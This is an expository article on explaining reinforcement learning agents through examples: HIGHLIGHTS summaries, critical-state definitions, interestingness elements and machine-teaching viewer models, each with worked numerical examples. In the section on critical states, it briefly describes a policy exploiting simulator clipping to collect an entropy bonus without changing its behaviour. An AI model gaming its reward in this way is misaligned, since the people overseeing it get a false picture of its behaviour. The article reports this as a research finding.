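# Prototype and exemplar explanations for sequential decision-making agents

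## Agents, policies and explanation by example

Prototype and exemplar explanations help people understand an automated decision-maker by showing them a handful of situations and what the system did in each, rather than a formula or a list of rules. When the system is an agent, a program that acts over many steps and whose earlier actions affect its later circumstances, the examples are single moments or short clips of behaviour. Most of these agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Explanation by example is a fairly small part of the work on explaining such agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 88 works that express an agent's behaviour in a readable form such as a decision tree, and 21 that summarise it by clips or critical moments.

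### A car on a track

A program that drives a car in a racing game receives a *state* many times a second, which is a description of its situation at that step. A single frame of the game would not show how fast the car is going, so the state may consist of the last few frames. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the state this way for the video games it studies. The program, or agent, responds with an *action*: steer left, steer right, accelerate or brake. The game then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, such as one point for each new stretch of track or a large deduction for leaving the road.

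An agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and the actions the agent takes in them, and the *episode reward* is the total reward from one run of the task.

Several methods for choosing examples depend on one further quantity, the *action value* or Q-value. It is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards:

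Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s with action a and then following π.

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. For example, on an empty straight the four actions might have similar values, such as 89, 89, 91 and 88, because the car can correct a small error a moment later. Just before a hairpin, braking might have a value of 85 and accelerating a value of 20. The spread between the values indicates how much the choice of action matters to the outcome, and a score that measures this spread is called *state importance*.

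A game has far too many states for a table of policies or values, so a neural network stands in for the table. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, split such a network into two parts:

π(s) = W f(s) + b.

The encoder f turns the state into a vector, the *embedding*, and a final linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns that vector into the network's output. Two states with nearly the same embedding therefore get nearly the same output, however different they look on the screen. This is why methods that learn prototypes usually compare embeddings rather than pixels.

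### Why a few cases might stand for the rest

A complete description of a policy would list every state with its action. If ten readings with ten possible values each were enough to describe the racing car's situation, there would be ten billion states, and a viewer who looked at one per second would need more than three centuries to see them all. Real agents face even more states. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, point out that an autonomous vehicle combines speed, weather, road conditions and the output of several sensors, and that even an experienced driver has never considered many of the resulting situations.

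The obvious alternative is to show people recordings of the agent, but Amir and Amir (2018) argue in *HIGHLIGHTS* that much of a recording is dull, as when a self-driving car is stuck in traffic for an hour, and that viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything informative happens. They therefore limit the number of trajectories to k, each a run of l consecutive states with their actions, and ask which k to show. The selected trajectories form a *policy summary*, a small set of examples chosen to convey the agent's overall behaviour.

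A summary can work only because policies have some regularity. The racing car brakes before hundreds of bends for much the same reason, so one clip can stand for all of them, but only if the viewer extends it to the right bends. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne note that people may generalise from such clips by trying to work out the agent's goal, or by simply learning which action goes with which kind of situation, and that nobody knows in advance which they will do.

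A summary is only one of the things a person might want. A passenger deciding whether to trust the car wants to know how it drives in general. After a sudden stop, the same passenger may want to understand that one action, and a similar case can help, such as the car braking at a similar bend. An engineer investigating a crash wants to know the cause. In Amir and colleagues' medical example, an explanation of a single decision gives the reasons for prescribing one drug to one patient, while a summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the agent would give each of them.

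Similar cases do not by themselves reveal causes. Suppose every hairpin in the game has a red-and-white kerb. A clip of the car braking at another hairpin is equally consistent with an agent that responds to the curve and one that responds to the paint. Telling them apart requires repainting the kerb and watching what the car does. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution against letting users assume causal relationships when an explanation supplies only correlations. They also distinguish explanations of what in a state led to an action, which training experiences shaped the agent, and how the agent behaves over the long term, and they place policy summaries in the last category.

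### Typical, important and boundary cases

An *exemplar* is an actual state or stretch of behaviour shown to a person as an example of what the agent does. A *prototype* is an exemplar, or a learned vector tied to one, that stands for a group of states. The literature uses these terms less strictly. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) call the word "prototype" "overloaded". They require a prototype to lie very close to a real training observation, whereas other researchers use the word for an average of several observations, which need not resemble any of them.

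If the car steers left both in a left-hand bend and when overtaking on a straight, the average embedding of all "steer left" states falls between these two groups of states and may not correspond to anything that happens on the track. The medoid, the real state with the smallest total distance to the others, is at least something one can show. But Vamshi and Yang argue that both choices often produce examples that are statistically central but tell a person little.

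The right choice of example depends on its purpose. A *typical* case resembles many others, such as the car holding its line on a straight. An *important* case is one where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. Amir and Amir give the example of a highway exit, since missing it means a long delay, whereas choosing between two city turns with similar arrival times hardly matters. A *boundary* case is one where the policy is about to switch actions, such as the last point on the straight where the car still accelerates.

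These categories can overlap, but a state can also belong to one and not another. At a fork where both branches lead to the finish equally fast, a tiny change in the state may change the action without affecting the outcome. In front of a wall, every action except braking may be disastrous, but the policy would still brake if the state were slightly different. A summary made of typical cases would show mostly straights and could leave out both situations, while one made of important cases would give a viewer a poor idea of what the car does most of the time. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne therefore list importance, coverage of varied situations and the likelihood of meeting a state as separate considerations. For a person choosing between two agents, they add states in which the agents would act differently.

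### From remembered cases to ProtoPNet

Explaining a decision by pointing to a precedent is older than deep learning. In case-based reasoning, a program handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones from memory. Researchers tried early on to combine this method with neural networks. The survey *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) lists a hybrid for data mining that dates from 2000.

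Li and colleagues built the comparison into an image classifier. Their network encodes a picture x as a vector z = f(x) and computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each of m learned prototype vectors pⱼ. It calculates the probability of each class from weighted sums of these distances. To keep the prototypes meaningful, one term in the training objective pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training picture, and another pulls every encoded picture towards at least one prototype. A second network, the decoder, turns vectors back into pictures so that users can see the prototypes. For a handwritten 9 that is hard to tell from a 4, Li and colleagues expect the nearest prototypes to include both digits, which would show the user that the case is borderline. With 15 prototypes, the network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for a comparable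 ordinary network.

Digits are easy, though. On natural photographs the decoder does not produce realistic images, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) observed in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, drops the decoder and compares parts of pictures. Each prototype stands for a patch, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network scores how closely any patch of the new picture matches it:

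similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ),

where d is the distance between the embedding of the best-matching patch and the prototype, and ε is a small constant. The score is high when d is near zero and falls towards zero as d grows. In one worked example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A last layer adds up the weighted scores for each species.

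Chen and colleagues replace a learned vector with the embedding of the nearest training patch of the same class, so that it can be shown. Much of the work on agents also uses this step, called *prototype projection*, but with the embedding of the nearest real state.

Because ProtoPNet computes its answer from the similarity scores, the explanation describes a calculation the model actually performs, but people may not be able to make sense of it. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, found that five of the ten prototypes for one bird, the western grebe, showed its neck. A prototype that seemed to show the neck of a rusty blackbird matched eyes and beaks in other photographs. In their user study, participants did not find many of the learned prototypes useful.

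### What sequences of decisions add

Unlike a classifier's labels, the racing car's actions affect the situations it faces next. Braking loses speed now and helps only on the far side of the bend, so a still image captioned "brake" omits what makes braking sensible. Amir and Amir therefore also show the steps before and after the chosen state. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne argue more generally that methods borrowed from image classification, which pick representative inputs for a classifier, don't account for how decisions affect outcomes, since a classifier has neither rewards nor transitions between states.

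Visual resemblance also becomes a less reliable guide to which action is needed. Two approaches to the same bend can look almost identical but differ in speed, so that one requires braking and the other does not. Scenes that look different can also require the same action for a similar reason. Ragodos and colleagues give the example of the video game character Mario, who has to jump when he meets either a pipe or a hole. A method that matches only appearances will miss this similarity, while one that matches only actions may pair scenes in which a viewer sees nothing in common.

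An agent's choices determine which states it visits, and so which states can supply examples. A classifier's answers, by contrast, do not change which test pictures it sees. A careful racing agent may never slide onto the grass, so examples selected from recordings of its runs cannot show how it would recover. States of a kind that the agent did not meet in training are called *out-of-distribution states*, and they are often the ones a safety engineer most wants to ask about.

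### Selecting, imitating and routing

Researchers use examples in different ways, and what an example is evidence of depends on its use. Here, *original agent* always means the trained agent that someone wants explained.

The least intrusive approach leaves the agent unchanged and selects examples from its behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir, builds a summary from clips around states where the agent's action values differ widely. The clips show what the agent did, but they don't explain how its network arrived at those actions, and the agent doesn't use them when it acts.

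Another approach trains an imitator, a second network that learns to copy the original agent from recorded states and actions. ProtoX, from Ragodos and colleagues, is an imitator that picks each action by similarity to learned prototypes, and it needs no access to the agent's internals or to the game. Its explanations are true of its own decisions. Applying them to the original agent requires at least high *action agreement*, the share of states in which the two pick the same action. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the explanations apply, because the two may pick the same action for different reasons. If every hairpin has painted kerbs, for example, an imitator that brakes for curves could agree at every hairpin with an agent that brakes for the kerbs. Milani and colleagues note that, in general, explanations from imitators describe the approximating model, not the original policy.

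The remaining option is to make the agent itself use prototypes to choose its actions. Kenny and colleagues do this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* with the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which wraps a trained network in a layer that must use prototypes chosen by people to select an action. They call the result interpretable by design, while Vamshi and Yang, who replace the hand-picked prototypes with automatically selected ones, call the same method post-hoc. Both labels fit, because the wrapper is added after training but the comparison with prototypes then helps determine what the car does. The wrapped agent is a different agent and might drive worse, so its episode reward needs checking against the original's. The encoder, which determines what counts as similar, remains as opaque as before.

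Training an agent with prototypes from the start avoids having two agents, so there is no separate original agent for the explanation to misrepresent. ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, learns its prototypes along with its policy. Each action it produces is a mixture of the actions tied to the prototypes, weighted by similarity.

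## Selecting the states where the choice of action matters most

The worth of a HIGHLIGHTS summary depends on which moments the algorithm picks. Amir and Amir define the importance of a state s as the gap between the highest and the lowest action value in it:

I(s) = max_a Q^π(s, a) − min_a Q^π(s, a).

By this measure, the racing car's empty straight scores 3, since the four values there were nearly equal, and the approach to the hairpin scores at least 65. The score comes from earlier work in which one program teaches another and can give only a limited amount of advice. The teacher does best to save it for states where a wrong action would harm the student a lot. A viewer with time for five clips is similarly limited.

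### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The algorithm works while the agent runs. It keeps a rolling record of the last l states and actions, and a list of at most k clips, each stored with the importance of the state it was built around. Each step of a run goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm adds the state and action to the rolling record, dropping the oldest entry if the record is full.
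2. It computes the importance of the state from the agent's own action values.
3. If the list has fewer than k clips, the state gets a place. If the list is full, the state gets a place only when its importance exceeds the lowest on the list, and the clip with that lowest score drops out.
4. A few steps later, the algorithm copies the rolling record into the new clip, which then shows what led up to the state and what came after it.

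After a state is added to the list, no other state can enter during a waiting period. Otherwise, one dramatic event could fill the list with overlapping clips.

For their Pac-Man agents, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept 5 clips of 40 steps, each containing the important state, the 29 steps before it and the 10 after it. The waiting period was 50 steps. Later researchers have used the same method with different settings. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed 8 clips of a highway simulator, with 10 steps on either side of the chosen state. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, still treat the diversity-seeking version of the algorithm as the standard video method for comparison, using 20 clips with a context of 5 steps.

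Selecting states during the run saves time and memory because the algorithm doesn't have to store whole games. It also makes the result depend on the order of events. Suppose a ghost approaches Pac-Man and the importance rises from 20 to 35 to 60. If 20 is high enough to make the list, the algorithm takes the first of these states, and the waiting period then excludes the one that scored 60. The clip continues for ten steps and may well include that state, but its stored score is still 20, so a less important event elsewhere can replace it. An offline version, which Amir and Amir say is easy to make, could score every state first and then select from the highest score down.

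### Which gap to measure

For example, an agent might face four states with three actions each. In A and D, it approaches the same wall at slightly different speeds, and two actions avoid the wall while the third hits it. B is a junction where one road is clearly the quickest and the other two are safe but slow. C is open road.

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
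|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, −50 | 60 | 1 | 20.3 |
| B | 10, 4, 3 | 7 | 6 | 4.3 |
| C | 9, 8.9, 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 8, 7, −50 | 58 | 1 | 19.7 |

If there is room for two clips, ranking states by the value of the best action minus that of the worst selects A and D. Both clips show that the car avoids walls, and the viewer doesn't see B, the only state where the agent has a clear preference among safe options. Ranking by best minus second-best puts B first, with A and D tied far below it.

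Septon and colleagues took this second measure from *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) and used it for a version of Pac-Man with nine possible actions. Four of the nine are diagonal moves, which the game converts into ordinary ones. The agents often ignored these redundant actions and always gave them low values, so the original formula, best value minus worst, would have compared the chosen move with a redundant one. For the highway simulator, which has five distinct actions, Septon and colleagues kept the original formula.

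The gap between the best and second-best action values can be small even when the choice of action matters a great deal, as in A and D. When hard braking and gentle braking both prevent a crash, their values are close and the state scores low, however disastrous the other actions would be. Redundant actions could also make scores too low. If a network learned equal values for "left" and for a diagonal that the game treats as "left", every state where left was the best move would score zero.

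The last column measures how much the agent would lose on average by acting at random. It ranks the four states in the same order as best minus worst, because with only three actions a single −50 lowers the average a lot. With ten actions, nine worth 10 and one worth −50, best minus worst is still 60, but best minus average is only 6 because an agent choosing at random would seldom pick the fatal action.

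### Keeping near-duplicates out

Amir and Amir's second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, addresses the repetition of A and D. It needs a distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their lists of features. The algorithm compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A state of modest importance can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar, more important state appears.

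Suppose that the four states arrive in the order A, B, C, D, that the summary has two places, and that C resembles B more than A. A and B fill the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with B and leaves C out, because C has an importance of 0.2 and B has 7. Plain HIGHLIGHTS would then replace B with D, which has an importance of 58. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares D with A, the state it more closely resembles, and leaves D out because A has an importance of 60. The summary therefore keeps A and B, one hazard and one junction.

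A different order can undo this. If A and D arrive first, they take both places, because the comparison applies only to replacements. B is then compared with the closer of the two and loses. If the order is C, B, A, D and A is closer to B than to C, A replaces B, and the summary ends with the wall and the open road. An offline version could avoid this dependence on order by going down the ranking and skipping any state too close to one already chosen. It would pick A, skip D and pick B every time, although someone would have to choose the distance threshold.

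Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, handle diversity in another way. When a new candidate brings the number of clips to k + 1, they keep the k clips that maximise

(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips).

If A and D are 0.05 apart and B is 0.8 from each of them, the pair A and D scores 0.0025, while either pair with B in it scores 0.64. B is selected even if it arrives last. The selection then depends mostly on how distance is defined. For the video game Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio defined it as the difference in game score between two moments, because they wanted clips from different stages of play. By that definition, two nearly identical hazards count as far apart if one comes early in the game and the other late.

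### Critical states

A person supervising a robot has to decide whether to let it act at all and, later, when to take over. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that such a person mainly needs to see the *critical states*, in which it matters greatly that the robot takes a certain action. They set a threshold t instead of a fixed number of clips, and they give two definitions. The first uses action values and is the "best minus average" of the table:

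C_π = { s : max_a Q^π(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q^π(s, a) > t },

where |A| is the number of actions. The second uses only the policy's own probabilities:

C_π = { s : H(π(·|s)) < t }, with H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s).

H is the *entropy* of the policy in that state. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes every action equally often.

Low entropy is informative only if the agent has a reason to act randomly elsewhere. Ordinary training maximizes only the return and may produce a nearly deterministic policy, for which every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore train their agents with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The agent then has a reason to act randomly except where a particular action increases the return enough to make up for the lost bonus.

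The two definitions can rank states differently. Suppose the policy in the four-state example picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Its entropy is then 0.02 in B, 0.58 in A and D, and 1.10 in C, which is practically the maximum for three actions. B is the most critical state by entropy, but A and D are the most critical by action values. The rankings differ because lowering the value of an action that the policy almost never picks hardly changes the probabilities, so values of −5 and −50 lead to nearly the same behaviour. Using a threshold reduces the disagreement. For example, cut-offs of 0.6 for the entropy and 4 for the value gap would both select A, B and D and leave out C.

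In practice, Huang and colleagues found the definition based on action values more reliable, because a policy may learn to exploit quirks of its environment to collect the entropy bonus. For example, if a simulator clips every steering command above 1 to full lock, a policy can vary its commands between 1.2 and 3 to keep its entropy high, even though the car steers at full lock every time.

Huang and colleagues want people to compare the robot's critical states with their own idea of the task. A car might treat slowing down as critical when there is plenty of room ahead, or fail to treat stopping at a red light as critical. It might also identify the right state but do the wrong thing in it. Huang and colleagues advise people to step in after deployment at any state that seems critical to them but was missing from the robot's set. This advice relies heavily on what people were not shown,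 and someone who has seen only a sample of the critical states cannot tell whether the policy neglects a red light or the sample left it out.

Criticality has since become a standard label for sorting states as well as for choosing clips. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a test that calls a state critical if the gap between the policy network's highest and lowest scores exceeds a threshold. If the scores are action values, the gap estimates how much the expected return depends on the choice of action. If they only determine action probabilities, the gap reflects how strongly the policy favours its most likely action over its least likely one, which is closer to the entropy definition.

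### Measures that need more than action values

The four-state table doesn't show how often the car meets each state or where each action leads. Sequeira and Gervasio collect this information by counting, as the agent learns and acts, the visits to each state, n(s), the actions taken there, n(s, a), and the states that followed, n(s, a, s′). They use these counts and the agent's value estimates to derive *interestingness elements*, kinds of moments that may show a viewer something about the agent's abilities.

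| Element | How it picks moments | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Most and least visited states | Visit counts |
| Certain and uncertain executions | States where the agent's actions are most concentrated or most evenly spread | Action counts for each state |
| Minima and maxima | States worth no more, or no less, than every state observed to follow them | State values and observed transitions |
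| Sequences | The most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, weighted by the value of its end | Action counts, transitions and state values |

The value of a state here is V(s) = max_a Q(s, a). A state is a minimum relative to the states that can follow it. State B, worth 10, would be a minimum if every state that could follow it were worth 12, but the table doesn't show whether this is the case. To find the sequences, Sequeira and Gervasio draw a graph with states as points and observed transitions as links, then apply a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The resulting clip shows the agent moving from a bad position to a good one.

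Execution certainty is also based on entropy, divided by ln N for N actions so that it ranges from 0 to 1. Sequeira and Gervasio calculate it from the actions the agent took, and in their Frogger experiments they count actions from both 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games. An "uncertain" state may therefore be one that was hard to learn, even if the trained agent always takes the same action there. They took the clips only from the test games, to avoid showing mistakes the agent made while exploring.

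Counting how often each state occurs is useful only if states recur. The Frogger agents receive four features with six possible values each, which allows at most 1,296 states. An agent that receives raw video frames would rarely see exactly the same state twice, so someone would have to group similar frames before counting how often each group occurs.

### When high entropy marks the critical step

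Sequeira and Gervasio regard an even spread of actions in a state (high entropy) as a sign that the agent needs more training there or should ask a person for help. Recent work on language-model agents uses high entropy to find the critical steps, whereas Huang and colleagues use low entropy.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, study search agents, which are language models that answer questions by searching the web and reading what they find. Asked where the husband of the writer Ruth Scurr graduated, such an agent first has to find out who he is and then search for his education. The state is everything gathered so far, and an action is a whole piece of text, such as a search query. Shen and colleagues define the criticality of a state as

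C(s) = standard deviation of the final reward when the agent draws different actions a′ from π(·|s).

After each sampled action, the model finishes the task by always choosing its most probable output, so the final reward varies only because of that action. In more than half of the 294 states, drawn from 70 questions, the choice of action had almost no effect on the final reward. In around 10%, the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. If an answer scores either 1 or 0, a standard deviation above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions lead to the right answer.

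Measuring this in every state takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use the entropy of the agent's actions as a stand-in. They estimate it by sampling several actions and averaging their negative log-probabilities, each adjusted for the action's length. The more critical states tended to have higher entropy (Cliff's delta = 0.42). Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen state from the more critical group has higher entropy than one from the less critical group about 71% of the time. CARL then concentrates training on the high-entropy steps and updates the model on 72% fewer actions than the usual method. CARL is a training method, and Shen and colleagues do not propose showing the selected steps to anyone.

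The disagreement with Huang and colleagues comes largely from which alternatives each definition includes. Best minus average includes every action, even those the agent never takes, while Shen and colleagues' measure includes only the actions the agent might plausibly take. In state A, under the same e^Q policy, the agent would almost never hit the wall, and treating the action values as final rewards gives a criticality of about 0.4, compared with 60 for best minus worst. A cliff edge where the agent always brakes would score exactly zero. This is sensible for training, because identical attempts give the agent nothing to learn from, but a passenger may very much want to see that the car brakes at cliffs.

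The training objectives differ too. Huang and colleagues reward their agents for acting randomly where little is at stake, so a narrow choice of actions indicates high stakes. Shen and colleagues set out an objective for search agents that rewards only the final answer, with no entropy bonus. Without that bonus, a spread of actions is more likely to mean that the model has several plausible ideas and no firm grounds for choosing among them. It can also mean that the choice is trivial. For example, "John Dunn education" and "John Dunn university" are different queries that may well lead to the same page. State C has the highest entropy of the four and the least at stake. Entropy alone cannot distinguish a trivial choice from a difficult one, so anyone using it to pick examples for people would also need some measure of the consequences.

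### Where the selection misleads

Errors in the action values carry over into every score based on them. The best-minus-worst score also depends on the value of the worst action, which is probably the least reliable. A trained agent hardly ever takes that action, so its estimate rests on early exploration or on generalisation from other states. Subtracting the lowest estimate from the highest also inflates the score. Suppose that four actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is then about 2.1σ, and with nine actions it is about 3.0σ. The algorithm then picks a handful of states out of many thousands, which favours those with the largest errors. If the network wrongly valued the third action in C at −60, that state's importance would jump from 0.2 to 69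 and it would head the list. The viewer would see a car on an open road and couldn't tell why the state had been selected.

Amir and Amir suspect that a similar error affected the summaries of their weaker Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200 and 400 games, compared with 2,000 for the best agent. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the agent in D estimated the value of hitting the wall at 6.5, the importance of D would fall to 1.5 and its clip would drop out of the summary, although a safety engineer would want to see that state more than any other. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents as one remedy. Another would be to force each action in a simulator and compare the results, much as Shen and colleagues do with sampled actions. This replaces the agent's estimates with observed outcomes but requires many extra runs.

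Accurate values can also produce a lopsided summary. One of Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agents received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river and 200 for any other death. In 2,000 test games it never died in the river, but cars hit it 3,604 times. Jumping into the water had by far the lowest value of any action on the riverbank, so selecting states by best minus worst action value would fill this agent's summary with riverbank scenes. These scenes would show that the frog never crosses the river, which is its main fault, but they would show the traffic that kills it only by chance.

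These methods suit some agents and tasks poorly. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that the earlier summary methods it reviews need a discrete set of actions to compute their scores. A robot arm can apply any torque within a range, and the worst possible torque is of little interest. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers summaries useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for something like a personal assistant.

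Even when the scores work as intended, none of the gap measures would select a routine state like C while a hazard or a junction was available. Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers do not give a single dramatic event too much weight. A caption could do this by stating, for example, that the event occurred in 2% of runs. Adding only the opposite extreme would not solve the problem, since Sequeira and Gervasio's participants could form wrong expectations from clips of only good or only bad moments. Admoni and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's interpretation of a policy depended heavily on which examples they saw. Someone who has watched A and B still has to guess what the car does at C, and none of these scores accounts for that guess.

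## Selecting examples for what the viewer has to infer

Researchers can also start from that guess. They assume some rule by which viewers extend what they have seen to new states, and then look for the examples from which a person following the rule would best recover the policy. This is *machine teaching*, which runs machine learning backwards: a learning program starts with data and arrives at a model, while a teacher starts with the model and looks for data that will lead a learner to it. For agents, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

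maximise ρ( π̂(T, M), π ) over all summaries T of k states with their actions.

Here M is the assumed viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy this viewer would reconstruct from T, and ρ measures how close that policy is to the agent's policy π.

Lage and colleagues compare two candidates for M. An *imitating* viewer copies the action from the most similar example and has no notion of a goal. A *reward-inferring* viewer works out which rewards would make the agent's actions sensible, then predicts what an agent with those rewards would do elsewhere. Working out rewards from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers have used it to let robots learn what people want, but here a person infers the agent's rewards. Both models have some support in psychology. Lage and colleagues cite studies in which people infer others' desires from their actions, and a theory that people classify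 new objects by their similarity to remembered ones.

### Coffee or charger

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with coffee at position 0, a charger at position 11 and ten cells in between. Each step has a penalty of c, and the run ends when the robot reaches the coffee or the charger. The robot goes left in cells 1 to 6 and right in cells 7 to 10. A summary can show at most two cells.

An imitating viewer who sees cells 6 and 7 gets all ten actions right, because every cell up to 5 is closer to 6 and every cell from 8 on is closer to 7. Cells 3 and 8 are more typical, since each lies near the middle of its stretch, but an imitating viewer who sees them instead gets cell 6 wrong. Cell 6 is three cells from 3 and only two from 8, so the viewer predicts that the robot goes right from there.

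A reward-inferring viewer wants to know how much more the coffee is worth to the robot than the charger. Call this difference D. From cell x the coffee is x steps away and the charger 11 − x, so going left is better when

D > (2x − 11)c.

The robot's move left from cell 6 shows that D is at least c, and its move right from cell 7 shows that D is at most 3c. Any value between these limits produces the same ten actions. The moves from cells 3 and 8 show only that D is between −5c and 5c, so the viewer can't determine which way the robot moves from cells 4 to 7. If the viewer assumes the middle of that range, D = 0, the prediction for cell 6 is again wrong.

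HIGHLIGHTS would rank the two most instructive cells, 6 and 7, last. If D is 2c, the gap between the action values is c in those cells and 2c everywhere else, where a wrong step adds one step out and one step back. A viewer learns most about the robot's priorities where they only just decide its action, and a mistake there does little harm.

The two viewers agree about this corridor but not about a longer one. If someone moves the charger to position 15, the reward-inferring viewer who saw cells 6 and 7 expects the robot to go left from every cell up to 8. The imitating viewer still expects it to go right from cell 7. The reward-inferring viewer is correct if the robot weighs coffee against walking, and the imitating viewer is correct if it has only learned a direction for each cell.

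### Teaching people a car's priorities

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to help passengers anticipate how a self-driving car will act in traffic they have not seen it handle. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance to other cars, acceleration and turning, and the paper assumes that viewers infer the weights from the car's behavior. Seeing the car cut in ahead of another reveals a good deal about how it trades safety against speed, whereas on an empty highway it keeps its lane at the speed limit whatever its weights are.

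The algorithm chose only the traffic scenes, and the car drove in each as it always would. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people, by contrast, perform a task differently when they mean to teach it, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning programs learn more from such demonstrations. An agent that changed its behavior in this way might teach better, but the viewer would no longer be watching its real policy.

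In the simplest version of the viewer model, inference is exact. The viewer discards every set of weights under which some other behaviour would have earned more than the behaviour on show. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, each comparison has the form

w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′) ) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of weights, a is the action the agent took in state s, a′ is an alternative, and μ(s, a) lists the total amount of each feature that the agent can expect after taking a. Each such constraint cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, as the move left from cell 6 rules out every D below c. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest number of demonstrations that pins the reward down as far as the agent's behaviour allows. They show that this is a case of the set cover problem, which asks for the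 fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. A greedy procedure, which keeps adding the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints, gives an efficient approximate answer.

Exact inference asks too much of people. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, a single scene was enough for an exact viewer, because every other candidate reward would have led to a slightly different path in it. People cannot see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore tried viewers who keep a candidate reward if its best path is close enough to the observed one, or who merely find it less probable the further apart the paths are:

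P(path | candidate) ∝ e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the two paths.

They measured the distance by the reward lost, by the physical gap between the paths, or by whether both paths followed the same strategy, such as merging behind the other car. This gave five distinct models.

The experiment drew on 21,216 highway scenes with one other car. In the informative scenes, the car had to choose between two strategies: merging ahead of the other car or behind it; following a car in front or overtaking it; or changing lanes for a tailgater or speeding up. Each participant watched the scenes chosen with one of the models, then saw six new scenes and picked the path, out of four, that best matched the car's style. The score was the participant's confidence, from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong.

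Among the 161 people whose answers counted, those taught with the physical-gap model and a fixed cut-off did best, and significantly better than those taught for exact inference (p = 0.025). This result somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the same answers to pick it as the best of the five. Most of the other models did little better than exact inference. The best model also did not clearly beat a random selection of scenes, which a further 28 people watched (p = 0.23).

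The participants' mistakes were more informative than their average scores. Participants who had seen the car merge behind another car, but never ahead of one, tended to expect it always to merge behind. They did worse on the strategy they hadn't seen than participants who had watched no merging at all. An imitating viewer who has seen only cell 6 makes the same mistake by predicting "left" for the whole corridor. A reward-inferring viewer would know only that D is at least c and would remain undecided about cells 7 to 10.

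Huang and colleagues then required the examples to include every strategy. In a follow-up with 53 people, the best viewer model combined with this requirement produced the highest scores, and its advantage over random selection was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random scenes that covered every strategy did not significantly beat random selection (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone does not capture how people extrapolate. They suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, or may first guess the strategy and then the path.

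### Summaries built for the wrong viewer

Lage and colleagues tested whether a wrong assumption about the viewer does harm. They used three tasks: a 9-by-9 grid whose tiles had five colours with different rewards, a small Pac-Man board, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent reads six blood measurements and switches two drugs on or off. They used Brown and Niekum's algorithm to choose examples for the viewer who infers rewards.

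Their imitating viewer is a little more refined than the one in the corridor. It treats the states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and predicts actions by spreading the examples' actions along the links. The selection algorithm adds one state at a time to the examples, each time choosing the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the rest.

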